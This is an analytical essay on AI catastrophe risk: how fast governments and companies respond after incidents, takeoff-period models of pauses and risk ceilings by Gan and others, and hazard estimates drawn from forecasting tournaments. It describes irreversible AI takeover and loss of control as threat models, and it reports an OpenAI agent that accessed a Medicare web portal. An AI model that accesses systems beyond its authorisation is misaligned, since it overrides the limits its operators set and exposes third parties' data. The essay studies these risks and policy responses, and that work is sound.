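More than nine-tenths of the 88 days had passed before OpenAI sent its email. The agency then took five days, including a weekend, to read it, check it and act. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, so the response may have been slow partly because little seemed to be at stake. People might move faster after a worse incident, but we can't tell from these two cases.

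Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed the portal three weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but OpenAI found this out only afterwards, in a review of past activity prompted by that intrusion. The w/(1 + w) result concerns the first event to happen, but a response can't begin until somebody notices an event. If many warnings go unnoticed for months, the effective w is lower than a later count of incidents would suggest. But noticing one warning can lead to the discovery of others, as it did here.

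*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government announced plans on 10 November for a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties", two months after OpenAI's email and nearly five months after the access itself. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027, so any legal duty will come more than six months after this warning, though the exact delay is not yet known.

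### From signature to effect

Laws add a further delay, because legislators usually leave time between passing a requirement and enforcing it. Illinois and New York passed laws in 2026 for developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. Both governors signed before the Hugging Face intrusion, so neither law was a reaction to it, but the dates show how long a response takes to come into force once a government has decided on it.

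Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's commentary *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect 179 days later, on 1 January 2027, a date that Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still gave at the end of November. But the most demanding duties start later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 1 January 2028, 544 days after the signing, as the date when developers must begin maintaining a safety framework and undergoing independent audits.

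In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, a lag of 280 days. The state has done some of the preparation in the meantime. It opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers may also change their practices before they have to, so the effective date is the latest the response can start if they comply.

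Start dates can also slip. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later, but the EU has postponed them. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* notes that the United States still had no comprehensive federal framework in November 2026. In September, the leaders of six technology companies joined a voluntary White House accord on internal oversight and outside audits, which needs no waiting period but which companies are free to ignore.

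Once in force, the New York law will shorten the lag between recognizing an incident and reporting it. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, allows 15 days for critical incidents. Under a rule like New York's, the 29 days between OpenAI's documenting the Medicare incident and its email could have shrunk to three, assuming the incident was serious enough to count. The 54 days before that would have stayed the same, because a reporting deadline doesn't make a company notice an incident sooner.

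### What lags like these would cost

The delay formula can convert these lags into risk, but only if we assume how fast the hazard is growing and how well the response works, neither of which anyone has measured. We assume here that the hazard starts at 0.02 a year and that a response, once begun, accumulates safeguards twice as fast as capability raises the hazard. The table gives the chance that a catastrophe ever happens for delays as long as those above. The hazard doubles every 2.3 years in one column, as in the earlier example, and every four months in the other.

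| Delay before the response starts | Hazard doubles every 2.3 years | Hazard doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 9 days (Hugging Face, access to containment) | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| 88 days (Medicare portal, access to shutdown) | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 280 days (RAISE Act, signature to effect) | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| 544 days (SB 315, signature to audit duties) | 13% | 34% |

With no delay, the faster world is safer, because its response is also faster and the danger ends sooner. A nine-day delay makes little difference to the risk in either world. A 544-day delay doubles the risk in the slower world and multiplies it by more than thirty in the faster one. In the faster world, the hazard doubles between four and five times before the response begins.

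## What does a full model of an AI takeoff period show?

The delay formula takes two rates as given, one for the growth of the hazard and one for the growth of safeguards. Both depend on how AI companies use their computer chips, since a chip that is training a stronger model can't also run safety experiments or answer customers' questions. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice for one leading AI company during the takeoff period. The model calculates the hazard each month from how the company divides its compute, meaning its chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

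### From compute to hazard

Compute, K, grows exponentially:

K(t) = K0 e^(Gt).

Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, an eightfold increase in 18 months. The company gives a share x to capability research, a share s to safety research and the rest to customers. At "full speed", the path without regulation, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It rises at the rate

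dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) represents the help that AI systems give to AI research, and Gan makes it ten times as large at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Over 18 months at full speed, compute growth multiplies the pace by √8, or about 2.8, and this help multiplies it by 10. Capability therefore rises 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

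Safety knowledge, S, plays the role of safeguards and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

The constant σ, about 0.086 a month, is the rate at which the company gains knowledge when it puts its usual 5 percent of compute into safety research. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because people also learn from systems already in use. The other half grows with compute, but with diminishing returns. If the company put all its compute into safety research, it would use 20 times as much as usual but learn only 2.74 times as fast.

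The hazard rate combines capability, pace and knowledge:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

As before, h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Knowledge lowers both by the same proportion. In the main version of the model, knowledge never loses its effect, so a month of research lowers the risk in every later month.

### Numbers "for the sake of example"

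The equations need a length for the takeoff period, a total risk and a value for σ. Gan took all three from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a blog post that proposes ways to slow American AI development. The post expresses high uncertainty about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers some concrete numbers "for the sake of example", including an 18-month length for a full-speed takeoff and a 75 percent risk. The example then adds a government cap on each company's risk, which independent assessors estimate from the company's "safety case", the evidence that its systems are safe. This regime lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

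The 18 months and the 75 percent fix the speed of the model and the height of its hazard curve. To get σ from the 40 percent, Gan had to assume what the regime would do, and modeled it as a 12-month pause at the very start, with compute held constant and safety research continuing at its usual share. The pause has to reduce the cumulative hazard from 1.386 (75 percent) to 0.511 (40 percent). If no hazard accumulated during the pause, e^(−12σ) × 1.386 would equal 0.511, so σ would be 0.083. The pause adds a small hazard, which raises σ to 0.086.

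Citing the model as evidence that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent would therefore be circular, because Gan calibrated the model to produce that drop. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard are equal throughout the full-speed path, and that three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range.

### The path at full speed

These values follow from the equations when the company develops at full speed.

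| Month | Capability F | Hazard rate, per month | Cumulative hazard so far | Catastrophe probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 75% |

The hazard rate rises about 250-fold, even though by the end safety knowledge cuts it to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The rise is faster than exponential, with the doubling time falling from about five months at the start to about 18 days in the final month. A rate of 1.20 a month, if it lasted a whole month, would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in that month.

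Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, and nearly half in the last one. Gan assumed that the upper half of the capability range holds three-quarters of the hazard, and it follows from the equation for capability that AI passes through that half in the last three months. If there is no catastrophe in the first year, the chance of one in the next six months is still 71 percent.

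### What a month's pause is worth

An early pause gives a company time to learn before the end of the period, when much of the hazard occurs, but state hazard continues during the pause. Gan compares these two effects for a company that pauses at some date and then develops exactly as it would have without the pause.

Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead at that date, w the state hazard of the current systems per month, and m the knowledge gained per month of pause. One more month of knowledge lowers all later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves mA. Waiting for the month adds w. The value of a month is therefore

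v = mA − w.

For a pause of δ months, the exposure falls as knowledge grows and adds up to w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m. The later hazard falls from A to Ae^(−mδ), a saving of (1 − e^(−mδ))A. Subtracting the first from the second gives

reduction in H = (mA − w) × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

The last factor is the length of the pause in effective months, which is 7.5 for a 12-month pause at the usual rate of learning. The sign of the change in risk depends only on mA − w, so a long pause reduces the risk whenever a short pause at the same date does. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives an earlier form of the condition, in which waiting is worthwhile until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard.

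| Pause begins in month | Hazard still ahead, A | Saved by a month's learning, mA | Added by a month's waiting, w | Value of a month, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Pausing for a month increases total risk from month 15.9 onward. By then the current systems are so dangerous that holding capability at that level adds more risk than the new knowledge removes. A 12-month pause starting in month 17 would raise the total risk from 75 to about 90 percent. If the company moved its capability-research compute into safety research during the pause, it would learn 2.16 times as fast, and pausing would remain worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gave all its compute to customers instead, pausing would be worthwhile only until month 14.8.

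In the formula, the company resumes at its old pace after a pause, but compute keeps growing during a real pause. The company could then pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces their state hazard. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would therefore lower the risk by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learned anything from it. But if faster progress made each step more dangerous, the same rapid catch-up could make the pause harmful.

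### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project believes that extra time is worth more late in an AI takeoff. It objects to fixed limits on research compute because most of the time they add comes while AI is still relatively weak, whereas "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". Its writers think that going too fast is riskier at that stage, and that a month then is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

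Letting σ rise with capability can test the point about usefulness in the model. Gan also considers what happens if knowledge goes out of date, so that only half of what researchers learn at the beginning still protects people at the end. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety.

| Safety research productivity | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
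|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples by the end | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples by the end | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A threefold rise in productivity doesn't by itself change the best time to start a pause, because early knowledge protects against more of the hazard. Waiting becomes clearly better only when productivity rises and knowledge is also lost. Even then, the best time is about halfway through the takeoff period, and pausing then instead of immediately lowers the risk by only three percentage points.

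A larger source of disagreement is what happens to dangerous systems during the pause. The AI Futures Project wants companies that catch their models misbehaving to withdraw them from use until they have good safeguards, and sees this as an advantage of regulating risk directly. In Gan's model, the company keeps using them. By the figures above, a pause in month 17 would become worthwhile if withdrawing the systems removed about 70 percent of their state hazard, provided researchers could still learn from them at the same rate.

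The way Gan fitted σ also favours early pauses. The safety-case regime is supposed to delay development mostly at high capability, but the pause that represents it comes at the start, when waiting does little harm. If the same pause came in month 15 and still had to bring the risk down to 40 percent, safety research would need to be nearly four times as productive. The two sides therefore can't settle their disagreement with this calibration.

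Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause. He assumes that safety progress is moderate until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, becomes very rapid for some weeks or months once researchers can study the actual system, stays fast for about another year and then gradually slows. Under many of his settings, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then wait for months or a few years before full deployment.

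Waiting does a different kind of harm in Bostrom's model, where ordinary people go on dying of disease and old age. He puts their remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, which corresponds to a hazard of 2.5 percent a year. In Gan's model, the exposure during a pause starts at almost the same level, 2.8 percent a year, but reaches 62 percent a year by month 15. Bostrom can recommend a late pause partly because in his model AGI is not yet in wide use while researchers work on it. He also considers the case where the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is available, and finds that this shortens the best pause.

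The goals differ too. Bostrom tries to maximise the length and quality of life of people alive today. He expects superintelligence to extend life to about 1,400 years, so in his simplest calculation, launching it immediately is better than never launching it unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds 97 percent. Someone trying to minimise the chance of catastrophe would accept only a much lower risk. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had left the best timing for minimising existential risk to future work.

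### A limit on monthly risk

Regulators could also limit the hazard rate itself. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk a month. If three companies each ran a risk of about 1 percent a month for 18 months, the total risk would be roughly 40 percent. If the regime stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, the same total would average closer to 0.6 percent per company per month. The project admits that its limit is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate.

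Gan asks when a regulator could promise both a limit of this kind and a limit on delay. The delay limit is 12 months, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. No capability level may arrive more than a year late, so the takeoff period can last at most 30 months. The risk ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Gan chose this value so that a company that slows only when it reaches the ceiling, and only as much as necessary, is delayed by exactly a year.

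Without safety knowledge, the state hazard at the end of the takeoff period would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down requires

S ≥ ln 57, or about 4.05.

If all compute goes to safety research, learning reaches its maximum rate of 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236 a month. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 of its 30 months for nothing but safety research. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value, no plan could keep both promises. Pausing at a different date would not help, because people still could not produce enough knowledge before the deadline.

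A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing AI and ignores step hazard. Gan therefore looks for a plan that works and proposes learn-then-replay. The company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

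With step hazard included, the final hazard before knowledge is 5.6 a month, and S has to reach 4.74. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, S rises by 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, which is just enough. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the fitted productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted productivity, Gan neither finds a plan that works nor rules one out.

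Under the plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. If regulators could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers after that. The five-year loss would then be 4.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

These results are sensitive to the illustrative 40 percent. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that its regime would lower the risk only to 60 percent, fitting the model to that figure would give a σ of 0.037 a month. With the same ceiling, the company would then need an S of 3.16 at the end but could reach only 3.00, even with 30 months of nothing but safety research, so no plan could keep both promises.

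A monthly ceiling also does little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, which gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better only because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan points out that a limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

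The total therefore depends on how a company meets the ceiling. The next table compares the ceiling with other rules, assuming a company slows down only at the ceiling and moves the freed compute into safety research. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every column. Gan adjusts each rule to use the whole year of delay, except the one that causes no delay.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research half as productive | Danger continues after the takeoff period |
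|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 16.4% | 40.3% | 10.7% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20.2% | 40.0% | 19.5% |
| More safety compute from customers, no delay | 45.9% | 60.1% | 42.1% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 62.7% | 66.8% | 63.2% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 64.5% | 95.8% | 22.7% |
| Only older AI models may help with AI research | 68.2% | 81.4% | 45.2% |

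The AI Futures Project considers risk limits the best option in principle and fixed compute shares a cruder substitute. In the main scenario, fixed compute shares lower the risk by 59 percentage points, while a risk limit lowers it by only 10.5. At full speed, the hazard doesn't reach the limit until month 13, so the company does little extra safety research before then and spends its year of delay with very dangerous systems. When safety research is half as productive, the company learns too little during that year to make up for the exposure.

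The comparison is partly unfair to risk limits, because real assessors could look ahead and require safety work before a company reached the ceiling. The AI Futures Project wants its assessors to do this, though it also worries that the regime might give companies too little reason to do long-term safety research. The ceiling does much better when danger continues after the takeoff period, since knowledge gained late then protects people for longer.

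### Customers, competitors and rival countries

Three companion papers use the same takeoff model to study who should bear the losses from safety work and whether competitors would cooperate. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extra safety compute comes entirely from customers, so AI development isn't delayed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, with more of the safety compute used early on. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting estimate. Of the rules tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss to customers.

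*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three companies. Each gains commercially from finishing first but counts only its own share of the danger. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent.

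The 18 months are again an input. Gan adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until racing companies chose to spend half their compute on capability research. No contest strength produces that choice if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 or 10 percent therefore can't use the model to explain racing at this speed.

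*Agreements Have a Clock* describes a different problem, which affects countries that agree to pause. Compute keeps growing while capability stands still, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up with the frontier. In the example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than six after two years. Each side would have less time to react and would have to spend more on monitoring. The monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring becomes half as expensive. A five-year pause, which the AI Futures Project has proposed elsewhere, would need additional measures, such as verified safety research on both sides.

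### What the results depend on

All four papers are unreviewed preprints by one author. Gan used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to derive and check the algebra, write the calibration and simulation code and edit the text, and reports having checked all the output. Readers can verify the full-speed path, the value of a month and the two productivity bounds with a calculator, using the printed equations. The comparison of rules is harder to verify because it depends on simulations. Verifying these results would not show whether the assumptions are realistic.

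Gan varied several of those assumptions. The 75 percent figure is higher than some other estimates, such as medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, so the paper repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The productivity bounds remain 0.57 and 0.69 in every case.

That stability arises because Gan lowers the hazard and the ceiling by the same factor and assumes that the year's pause reduces the hazard in the same proportion as before. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, for example, the ceiling falls from 0.0492 to 0.0102 a month. The ratio between the final hazard and the ceiling therefore stays the same, and so does the knowledge required. The last date on which a pause is worthwhile doesn't change either, because mA and w shrink together. But the total risk left by learn-then-replay falls from 8 percent to about 1.7 percent when the full-speed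 risk is 25 percent, and to 0.3 percent when it is 5 percent.

A longer takeoff period affects more of the results. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, the two bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, since people have more time to learn. But customers lose much more under learn-then-replay, 43 percent of five-year services. The case for a later pause also becomes stronger. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause moves from month 9.2 to month 26.1, and starting then instead of immediately saves six percentage points rather than three.

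Perhaps the most consequential assumption is that the hazard stops when the takeoff period ends. Gan suggests that AI systems that still obey people at that point could help align their successors. The model doesn't include this mechanism, and the hazard simply drops from 1.20 a month to zero. Step hazard would end if capability stopped rising, but a state hazard of about 0.60 a month would remain. If safety knowledge kept growing at 0.086 a month and nothing else changed, the remaining cumulative hazard would be 0.60/0.086, or about 7. That is five times the hazard of the whole takeoff period, and it would make catastrophe nearly certain.

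Gan tests this kind of continuing danger, but rescales the hazard so that the total risk at full speed remains 75 percent. The last column of the table uses the rescaled hazard to compare the rules when danger continues. But the 75 percent in the original example covered only the takeoff period, so spreading it over a longer period assumes a less dangerous takeoff than the one the AI Futures Project described.

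## Can the hazard of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Every result of the takeoff model depends on a hazard that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent. Engineers and actuaries usually estimate a hazard rate by counting failures. If 1,000 pumps run for a year and 20 fail, the rate is about 0.02 a year. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and we can observe only one world, so the same calculation gives a rate of zero from a very short record.

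### What a quiet record can rule out

A record with no events still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the hazard rate is constant at λ, the chance of getting through T years without an event is e^(−λT). A high rate makes a long quiet period unlikely, and by convention statisticians reject any rate that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. At 95 percent confidence, therefore,

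λ is at most about 3/T.

About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe limit the hazard to 0.75 a year, which would mean a 53 percent chance of catastrophe every year. A hundred such years would limit it to 0.03. The four-year bound excludes almost no one's estimate of the hazard in those years. The record also helps little in choosing between lower rates. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96.1 percent at a hazard of 0.01 a year and 99.6 percent at 0.001, so somebody who began by thinking these two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 49 percent probability.

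The bound also assumes that the rate never changed. If it has been rising, the quiet record limits only the cumulative hazard, H, to about 3. For a hazard that grows at rate g, H equals λ(T) × (1 − e^(−gT))/g, where λ(T) is the rate today, so

λ(T) is at most about 3g/(1 − e^(−gT)).

This limit never drops below 3g, however large T is. With g at 0.3, as in the earlier examples, a century without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a present hazard as high as 0.9 a year, thirty times the limit for a constant rate. Most of the exposure would have come in the last few years, so the earlier decades add almost no information.

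*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example from another field. It models a civilisation in which a number of actors could each use a civilisation-ending technology. If the median survival time is 600 years with a fixed number of actors, it drops to about 190 years when that number grows by 1 percent a year. The difference would be hard to see at first, because the chance of surviving the first twenty years is 97.7 percent with a fixed number of actors and 97.5 percent with a growing number.

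A person's risk of death has a constant part and a part that rises roughly exponentially with age. Actuaries can measure the rise because they have records of millions of deaths. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* suggests that dangerous new technologies may raise humanity's hazard in a similar way, but we can't measure that rise as actuaries do, because there is only one humanity to observe and it has not died out.

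Extinction poses a further difficulty because only survivors can observe the record. Suppose 1,000 worlds face a hazard of 5 percent a year for a century. About seven survive, and their historians see the same record as historians in a perfectly safe world, a century without extinction. Given that someone is there to observe it, this record is certain at any hazard rate, so the 3/T bound no longer follows. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own existence as evidence of a low hazard. The problem is less severe for catastrophes that leave people alive to notice them, such as a permanent loss of control.

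Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) had a much longer record for natural extinction, since Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years and the genus Homo for about two million. They rejected yearly rates that would give less than a 10 percent chance of surviving that long, which is a looser convention than 95 percent and replaces the 3 with ln 10, or 2.3. The resulting yearly limit is one in 87,000 for the species and, as mentioned earlier, one in 870,000 for the genus. The observer problem affects their comparison with other mammals much less, because many mammal species could disappear and people would still be here to count them.

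A long record can therefore make the bound tight, and other species can provide a check on it, but neither helps with a new danger. The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over the past few hundred thousand years, and advanced AI did not exist for nearly all of that time. We also have no other civilisations that built AI to compare with ours, as we can compare humans with other mammals.

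### What dated forecasts imply

The other source of numbers is judgement. A forecast for one date gives the cumulative hazard up to that date. Forecasts for two dates also give the hazard between them. If P1 is the probability of catastrophe by the first date and P2 the probability by the second, the survival probabilities are 1 − P1 and 1 − P2. Each is e raised to minus the cumulative hazard so far, so dividing one by the other leaves only the hazard that accrues in between:

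H between the dates = ln[(1 − P1)/(1 − P2)].

Dividing the total hazard over a period by the number of years gives the average yearly rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 in a similar way to estimate how much engineered pandemics add to yearly risk.

Those forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a history of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the medians for AI. Extinction here means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The tournament also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of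 humanity within five years.

The last three columns of the table show these medians converted to average hazards, in chances per million per year. The averages start from the end of October 2022, and "by 2030" is taken to mean by the end of that year.

| Event and group | Median probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Hazard to 2030 | Hazard 2030–2050 | Hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% | 24 | 540 | 390 |
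| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% | 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| Over 10% die, AI experts | 0.35%, 5%, 12% | 430 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Over 10% die, superforecasters | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% | 12 | 360 | 280 |

For example, H for the experts' extinction hazard between 2030 and 2050 is ln(0.9998/0.989), or 0.0109. Over twenty years, this is an average of 0.00054 a year, or 540 in a million.

The two groups disagree about timing as well as the total. After 2050, the experts' extinction hazard falls by more than a quarter, while the superforecasters' rises almost fivefold. Both groups' hazards for the broader catastrophe fall, however. One person could consistently hold both of the superforecasters' views if they expected AI to be able to kill on a large scale decades before it could reach the last few thousand people. Some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to make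 the great effort needed to kill people in very remote places.

The medians may not match any one person's view, because a different person may be in the middle at each date. Suppose three forecasters consider two periods of equal length. The first gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of the first period and 6 percent by the end of the second, the next gives 4 and 20, and the last gives 5 and 6. The medians are 4 and 6 percent, a pair that none of them gave. These medians imply that the hazard halves in the second period, although two of the three forecasters think it rises several times over. A proper survival curve requires calculating each person's hazards first and then taking the median.

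Small differences between forecasts also have large effects on the implied hazard. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the experts' were 6 and 7 percent. These medians imply an annual hazard in the twenty-second century of about 200 in a million for the superforecasters and 110 in a million for the experts, so the group that is more optimistic overall has the higher hazard in that century. Expert medians of 5.5 and 7.5 percent would have implied about 210 in a million, and medians of 6.4 and 6.6 percent would have implied about 20 in a million.

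The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent panel's estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The panel answered in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians are below, with the implied hazards again in chances per million a year.

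| AI progress by 2030 | Median probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Hazard to 2030 | Hazard 2030–2050 | Hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 180 | 460 | 200 |
| Rapid | 1%, 5%, 10% | 2,200 | 2,100 | 1,100 |

Rapid progress raises the hazard about twelvefold before 2030 and about fivefold afterwards. Even so, a hazard of 2,200 in a million a year is about 400 times lower than the average rate implied by the AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure. However, the 75 percent figure is for a different event and covers only the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff.

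These averages don't show how the risk is distributed between the dates. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out that a one-off danger, such as the arrival of a particular technology, lowers the survival curve in a single step. If nobody knows when the step will come, the curve declines gradually by the same total amount. A forecaster who expects one very dangerous year at some unknown point between 2030 and 2050 could therefore give the same probabilities as one who expects twenty years of steady risk. Their dated forecasts would not reveal that they disagree about whether a pause during those years adds danger.

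The tournament's short-range questions have started to resolve, but the results so far don't show which group to believe about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030. Human survival until then would not help show which group is right about extinction, since the experts gave it a 99.98 percent chance and the superforecasters 99.9999 percent.

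The definition of the event can matter more than the choice of group. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. A "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a collapse of democratic norms. A model of human extinction that used a hazard rate derived from these answers would greatly overstate the danger.

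### Three shapes for the next thousand years

Forecasts up to 2100 do not determine the hazard after that date. Suppose the risk of extinction from all causes is 1 percent over the next 75 years, close to the superforecasters' median for the period to 2100. If the danger then ends, the risk over a thousand years is still 1 percent. If the hazard stays constant throughout, the risk is 12.5 percent, and if the hazard grows by 0.5 percent a year throughout, it is 96 percent. At year 125, the cumulative risks in the three cases are still close together, at 1.0, 1.7 and 1.9 percent.

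Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez systematically compares three hazard structures. He uses them to answer how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question he calls "deliberately ill-posed".

A time of perils is a limited period of high risk, after which the hazard drops. This matters in ethics because it affects how much there is to gain from surviving the present. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century is as dangerous as this one, people who survive this century will probably not last long anyway. High risk now doesn't weaken the case in this way if the danger is temporary, because survivors would then face a lower risk.

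The second structure is a continuous-time Markov chain. The world moves between a few states at rates that depend only on its current state, and collapse is a state it cannot leave. The earlier race between correction and catastrophe is a very small example, with one starting state and two final ones. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a forum post, applies the method to estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord and notes that insurers and epidemiologists already use such models. A chain gives a probability for every possible date of collapse as well as the total probability of collapse.

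In the third structure, the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance change over time, and nobody observes either directly. This structure resembles the exponential model of rising capability and growing safeguards, but includes a causal model of how capability and governance change.

Sepulveda-Jimenez started from a range of plausible rates and allowed them to be correlated, so that a world with one high rate tends to have others. He tied the natural background rate, which he describes as the only rate that evidence can identify, to the bound by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Then he updated the range using the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

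The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranged from about 0.01 in a "post-alignment" case to about 0.49 in one version of the causal model. As constant rates, these would be about 10 and 670 in a million per year. This gap was wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and nearly all of it came from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term existential risk reflects the modeller's assumptions and does not measure the risk.

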